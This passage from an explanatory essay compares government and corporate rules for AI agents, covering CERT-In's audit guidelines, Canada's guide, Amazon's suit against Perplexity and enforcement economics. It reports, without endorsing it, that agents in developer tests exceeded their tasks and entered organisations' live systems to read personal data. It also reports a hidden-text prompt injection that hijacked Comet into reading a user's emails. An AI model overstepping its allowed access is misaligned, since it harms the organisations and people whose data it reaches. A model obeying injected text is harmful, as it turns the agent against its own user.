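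The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked for evidence on agent security, including ways to limit and monitor the environments where agents run. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards, alongside work on how an agent should prove its identity and permissions. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them compulsory.

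The advice for machinery is stricter. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions for these systems. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a standing connection back into it.

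In a water plant, a model might receive copies of the pressure readings and suggest changes, which an engineer would make or reject. An attacker who hijacked the model could make it give bad advice but couldn't open a valve. This works only while the engineer can still run the plant without the model, and Canada's guide warns that people who hand decisions to agents may lose that skill.

China has taken a narrower and blunter approach. In March 2026 the authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some also had to report existing installations for a security check. Around the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw. Treating the two groups differently makes some sense, because a start-up has far less to lose than a state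 bank. But restricting one product does little about similar agents, which several Chinese technology companies were already selling.

### India's audit guidelines

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has tried to make such advice auditable. Its guidelines of 4 November 2026 require organisations to classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The factors include how much an agent decides by itself, how sensitive its data is, and whether the organisation could reverse the damage. The level of human oversight and the depth, frequency and independence of audits vary by tier. The guidelines therefore allow risky uses with more oversight and auditing, whereas the six agencies advise against them altogether.

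Organisations must also report AI security incidents within six hours, keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all AI components. If the payment agent's clock runs four minutes behind the bank's, investigators cannot be sure whether the agent paid a bill before or after it read a suspicious email.

CERT-In's guidelines use the word "must", but they may not be legally binding. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that they don't identify their legal basis, when they apply, or what happens to organisations that ignore them. India also has no comprehensive AI law (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). However, the law firm JSA (2026) notes that India's Information Technology Act lets CERT-In issue directions as well as guidelines.

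CERT-In used that power in 2022 to require that cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, be reported within six hours and that logs be kept for 180 days. Breaking those directions can lead to a fine or prison. So the reporting and logging duties probably bind Indian companies already, while the four tiers and the audits may not.

The six-hour reporting deadline starts to run only when an organisation notices an incident or hears about it, so it achieves little when the victim notices nothing, as in an incident from a few weeks earlier. A 15 October notice in CERT-In's *Advisories* describes AI agents that exceeded their assigned tasks while their developers were testing them on the internet. The agents got into the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data, using login details that the organisations had left exposed in places such as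 public code. None of the organisations detected this, and CERT-In learned of it because the developers came forward.

The organisations in these cases had not necessarily deployed an agent. The agents belonged to developers who were still studying them, so rules for organisations that use agents would not have addressed the problem. A duty on developers to report such access would address it, and so would ordinary security, because CERT-In found that the weaknesses were conventional.

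The same notice describes criminals who used open-source agent tools against Indian targets. The time between breaking in and doing the final damage fell from days to a few hours, so a report sent after six hours could arrive too late to help that victim, though it could still warn the next one. CERT-In also saw the attackers return within days, on a larger scale, to victims who had fixed only part of the problem.

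| Guidance | Addressed to | Most distinctive limit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | None |
| Canada | Federal departments | Read-only access by default | Advice, linked to a binding directive |
| India, November 2026 | Government and companies | Oversight and audits that depend on the risk tier | Unclear, but older duties on reports and logs are binding |
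| Singapore, January 2026 | Companies | Approval at significant points | None |
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | Operators of industrial equipment | No safety decisions by language models | None |
| China, March 2026 | State bodies and state-owned companies | No OpenClaw on office computers | Instructions from the state to its own institutions |

Under Canada's guide, a clerk would confirm every payment the payment agent makes, because a bank often can't reverse one. Under Singapore's, the agent could pay small bills without a clerk's confirmation. Under the six agencies' advice, the company might not be able to use the agent at all if supplier records count as sensitive.

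### Low-risk tasks in practice

Governments themselves don't confine agents to low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge in their guidance that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, supporting "mission-critical capabilities". One partner, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Pentagon, which launched Agent Network the month after the guidance came out. Agent Network's agents only offer options to commanders, so people arguably keep the risky part of the job, but the agents also read data from intelligence systems, which is clearly sensitive.

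CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The guidance cites no survey to support this. In the survey of large organisations mentioned earlier, most said their agents do only simple work. Both may be true, because an agent doing a simple task can still have broad access. For example, an agent that only files invoices may use a login that also lets it change them.

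The strict rule has a good argument behind it. The agencies think current tests of agents can miss critical security problems, and a company that can't measure a risk has reason to use agents only where mistakes would do little harm. But the rule works badly in computer security. Disconnecting an infected server is a high-impact action, so an organisation that followed the advice literally would wait for a person while attackers like those in India finished their work. The agencies allow high-impact actions with prior human approval, but this helps only if someone is available to give it.

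A company may find a limit on the maximum loss easier to apply than the label "low-risk", because it knows how large a loss it could survive.

### Staff who use AI without approval

An organisation that restricts its official agents may find that employees use their own. In 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division let its engineers use ChatGPT, and within weeks some had pasted confidential source code into it. Samsung responded by banning such tools on company devices, but engineers facing deadlines could still use them on their own phones.

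Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common. In a 2025 survey for Microsoft, 71% of UK employees said they had used consumer AI tools at work without their employer's approval, and 51% did so every week. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that almost half of employees who use AI had broken company policy with it. Microsoft sells approved tools, so it benefits when employers worry about unapproved ones. These surveys are also mostly about chatbots, which can leak data but can't make payments.

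They also don't prove that restrictions cause the problem. In the Microsoft survey, 28% of people using unapproved tools said their employer didn't provide an approved one, and 41% said they were used to the tools from home. Offering a good official agent would probably win over the first group more easily than the second.

A ban can even increase the total risk. If everyone who wants an agent would otherwise use the approved one,

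*a ban lowers risk if share of users who ignore it × (risk of their own tool ÷ risk of the approved tool) is below 1*

Suppose a personal agent is five times as risky as the company's, because it has no spending cap and keeps no logs the company can see. If 10% of users ignore the ban, the company's risk falls by half, but if 30% ignore it, the risk rises by half. To choose well, the company would need to know how much riskier personal agents are and how many employees use them despite the ban, and those employees have little reason to admit it.

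The danger grows when the personal tool is an agent. A clerk who installs one on a work laptop while logged in to the bank gives it all of the clerk's authority. The payment software can't distinguish the agent from the clerk, so limits written for the official agent don't apply. The bank's limit on the clerk's account still applies, which is another reason to give both people and software only the authority they need.

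According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, look for unauthorised use, and require approval before staff upload sensitive information to public tools. It also recommends that they define operational boundaries for their official agents and have an emergency shutdown. An inventory helps most if employees can admit to using a tool without being punished.

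### Websites that exclude agents

The owner of a website can also restrict where an agent goes, even if the agent's user objects. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of bypassing a technical block within a day. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

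In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge thought Amazon was likely to show that the agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's, and that US computer-fraud law requires Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order about a week later.

Amazon has a reasonable security argument. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that hidden text in a web page could hijack Comet and make it read a user's emails. A shop that allows such an agent may have to deal with fraudulent orders and angry customers. The shop also can't inspect the agent's safeguards, so blocking the agent may be its only control.

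But Amazon has commercial reasons too. It earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, and ads have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. Amazon also runs its own agents, including one that buys goods from other companies' websites. If every large shop can admit its own agent and shut out the rest, customers may be left with agents that work for the shop.

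A site can also forbid agents in its terms of use. In early 2026 eBay changed its user agreement to bar AI agents from accessing its services for any purpose without its permission. The ban covers agents that only search and compare prices as well as those that place orders. A narrower rule could let agents search but require a person to make the purchase, though a site can't easily check whether a person or an agent placed the order.

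Excluding agents from a site helps protect the site but does little to protect the user, because an agent that Amazon turns away can use the same credit card at a shop with worse security.

### Legal options

Governments that want more than advice have several ways to impose limits, and each has its own weak point.

| Option | Whom it binds | What someone checks | A way round it | Who bears the cost |
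|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | The developer or operator | Evidence that the agent is safe for stated uses | Change the agent after approval, or describe it as something else | Applicants, and customers who have to wait |
| Duties on the operator | The organisation using the agent | Logs, incident reports and named overseers | Produce the paperwork without real oversight | The operator, with small firms paying most per task |
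| Ban in a named setting | Organisations and staff in that setting | Whether anyone has installed or connected an agent | Use a personal device or a product the ban doesn't name | People who lose a useful tool |
| Compulsory cap on authority or speed | The operator, or the bank or platform enforcing the cap | Whether the software blocks an action above the limit | Split the work among several agents | Users with large but legitimate jobs |
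| Liability for harm | Whoever the court holds responsible | What caused the harm, after it happens | Shift the blame by contract, or go bankrupt | The victim until the case ends, then the defendant or an insurer |
| Purchasing conditions | Suppliers to that buyer | The contract and the supplier's tests | Obtain a waiver, or sell a weaker version elsewhere | The supplier at first, then the buyer through higher prices |

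Approval in advance suits products that stay the same. Driverless cars and medical software already need it, but they change less often than agents do. If a vendor replaces the underlying model every two months and approval takes six, each version is three releases old by the time a company can use it. Regulators could instead approve the limits around the model, such as a spending cap in a bank's software, which don't change when the model does.

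Part of the EU AI Act places duties on the operator, which knows most about how it uses the agent. But the resulting records look the same whether a clerk studied each payment or approved them all without checking.

A compulsory cap is easier to verify, because an inspector can submit a payment above the limit and see whether the software blocks it. But if the cap is $50,000 per agent, a company with ten agents could still lose $500,000 to one malicious email that fools them all. The cap should therefore cover all of a company's agents together, and the bank can add up their payments more easily than any single agent's vendor can.

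Holding companies liable for what their AI agents do requires no inspectors and lets each company choose its own safeguards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its agent for a contract the agent had agreed to.

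Liability deters a company less when it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. A firm with $1 million in assets that causes a $3 million loss can lose only $1 million, so it has reason to take the risk only a third as seriously as it should. Compulsory insurance would correct this if insurers charged more for agents with weak limits, but insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices.

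A new EU directive on product liability also has gaps. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving negligence. It covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a company's purely financial losses. A company whose payment agent sent $50,000 to a thief would have to rely on a contract that the agent's vendor probably wrote.

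A large buyer can set rules for AI faster than a legislature can. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing and human oversight, to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. Senior officials in each agency can waive the requirements. Buyers may also push for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic's limits on Claude.

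### One rule for every company

A company may want to limit its agents but fear losing business to a rival that doesn't. A rule that applies to both can remove this fear. How much business a company could lose varies a great deal. A company that pays its suppliers a day later than a rival loses almost nothing, but a vendor whose invoice agent keeps asking for approval may lose a sale to one whose agent doesn't, because buyers notice the interruptions during a trial and may never see an attack.

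The rule also has to be enforceable, or it makes the careful company's position worse by adding costs that a dishonest rival avoids. For a company that considers only money,

*breaking the rule pays if annual saving > chance of being caught in a year × penalty*

Suppose a law required a clerk to approve every payment. At $40 an hour, two and a half hours of approvals a day would cost about $25,000 over 250 working days. If inspectors catch one violator in 50 each year, the penalty must exceed $1.25 million for obeying to be cheaper. If bank records expose half of the violators, the threshold falls to $50,000. A modest penalty can therefore enforce a rule when violations show up in someone else's records, but those records don't show whether the clerk read the invoice.

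Uniform rules also cost some companies more than others. CERT-In makes no exception for small firms when their systems are high-risk or critical, which is sensible because attackers can use a small supplier to get into a large customer. But if an annual audit costs $20,000, a company whose agent handles 154 invoices a day pays about 52 cents per invoice, while a company with ten a day pays $8. A clerk who takes five minutes per invoice costs only $3.33, so the smaller company should either give up the agent or have its vendor arrange one audit for all the vendor's customers.

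Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself honestly, but may let in one that poses as Chrome. Requiring all agents to identify themselves would remove this disadvantage for honest agents only if sites could detect those that break the rule. Developers would also want some assurance that sites wouldn't use the identification to block competitors.

Domestic rules don't restrain criminals or companies outside their jurisdiction. This matters a lot for an organisation defending its network against attackers who need only a few hours. It matters little for the payment agent, because its safeguards work whether or not others show restraint.

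Identical rules can also help attackers. If the law fixed one approval threshold, fraudsters could bill just under it at every company. US rules for stockbrokers avoid this by requiring each broker to set its own limits and enforce them automatically. A law on payment agents could do the same, and each company could keep its threshold secret.
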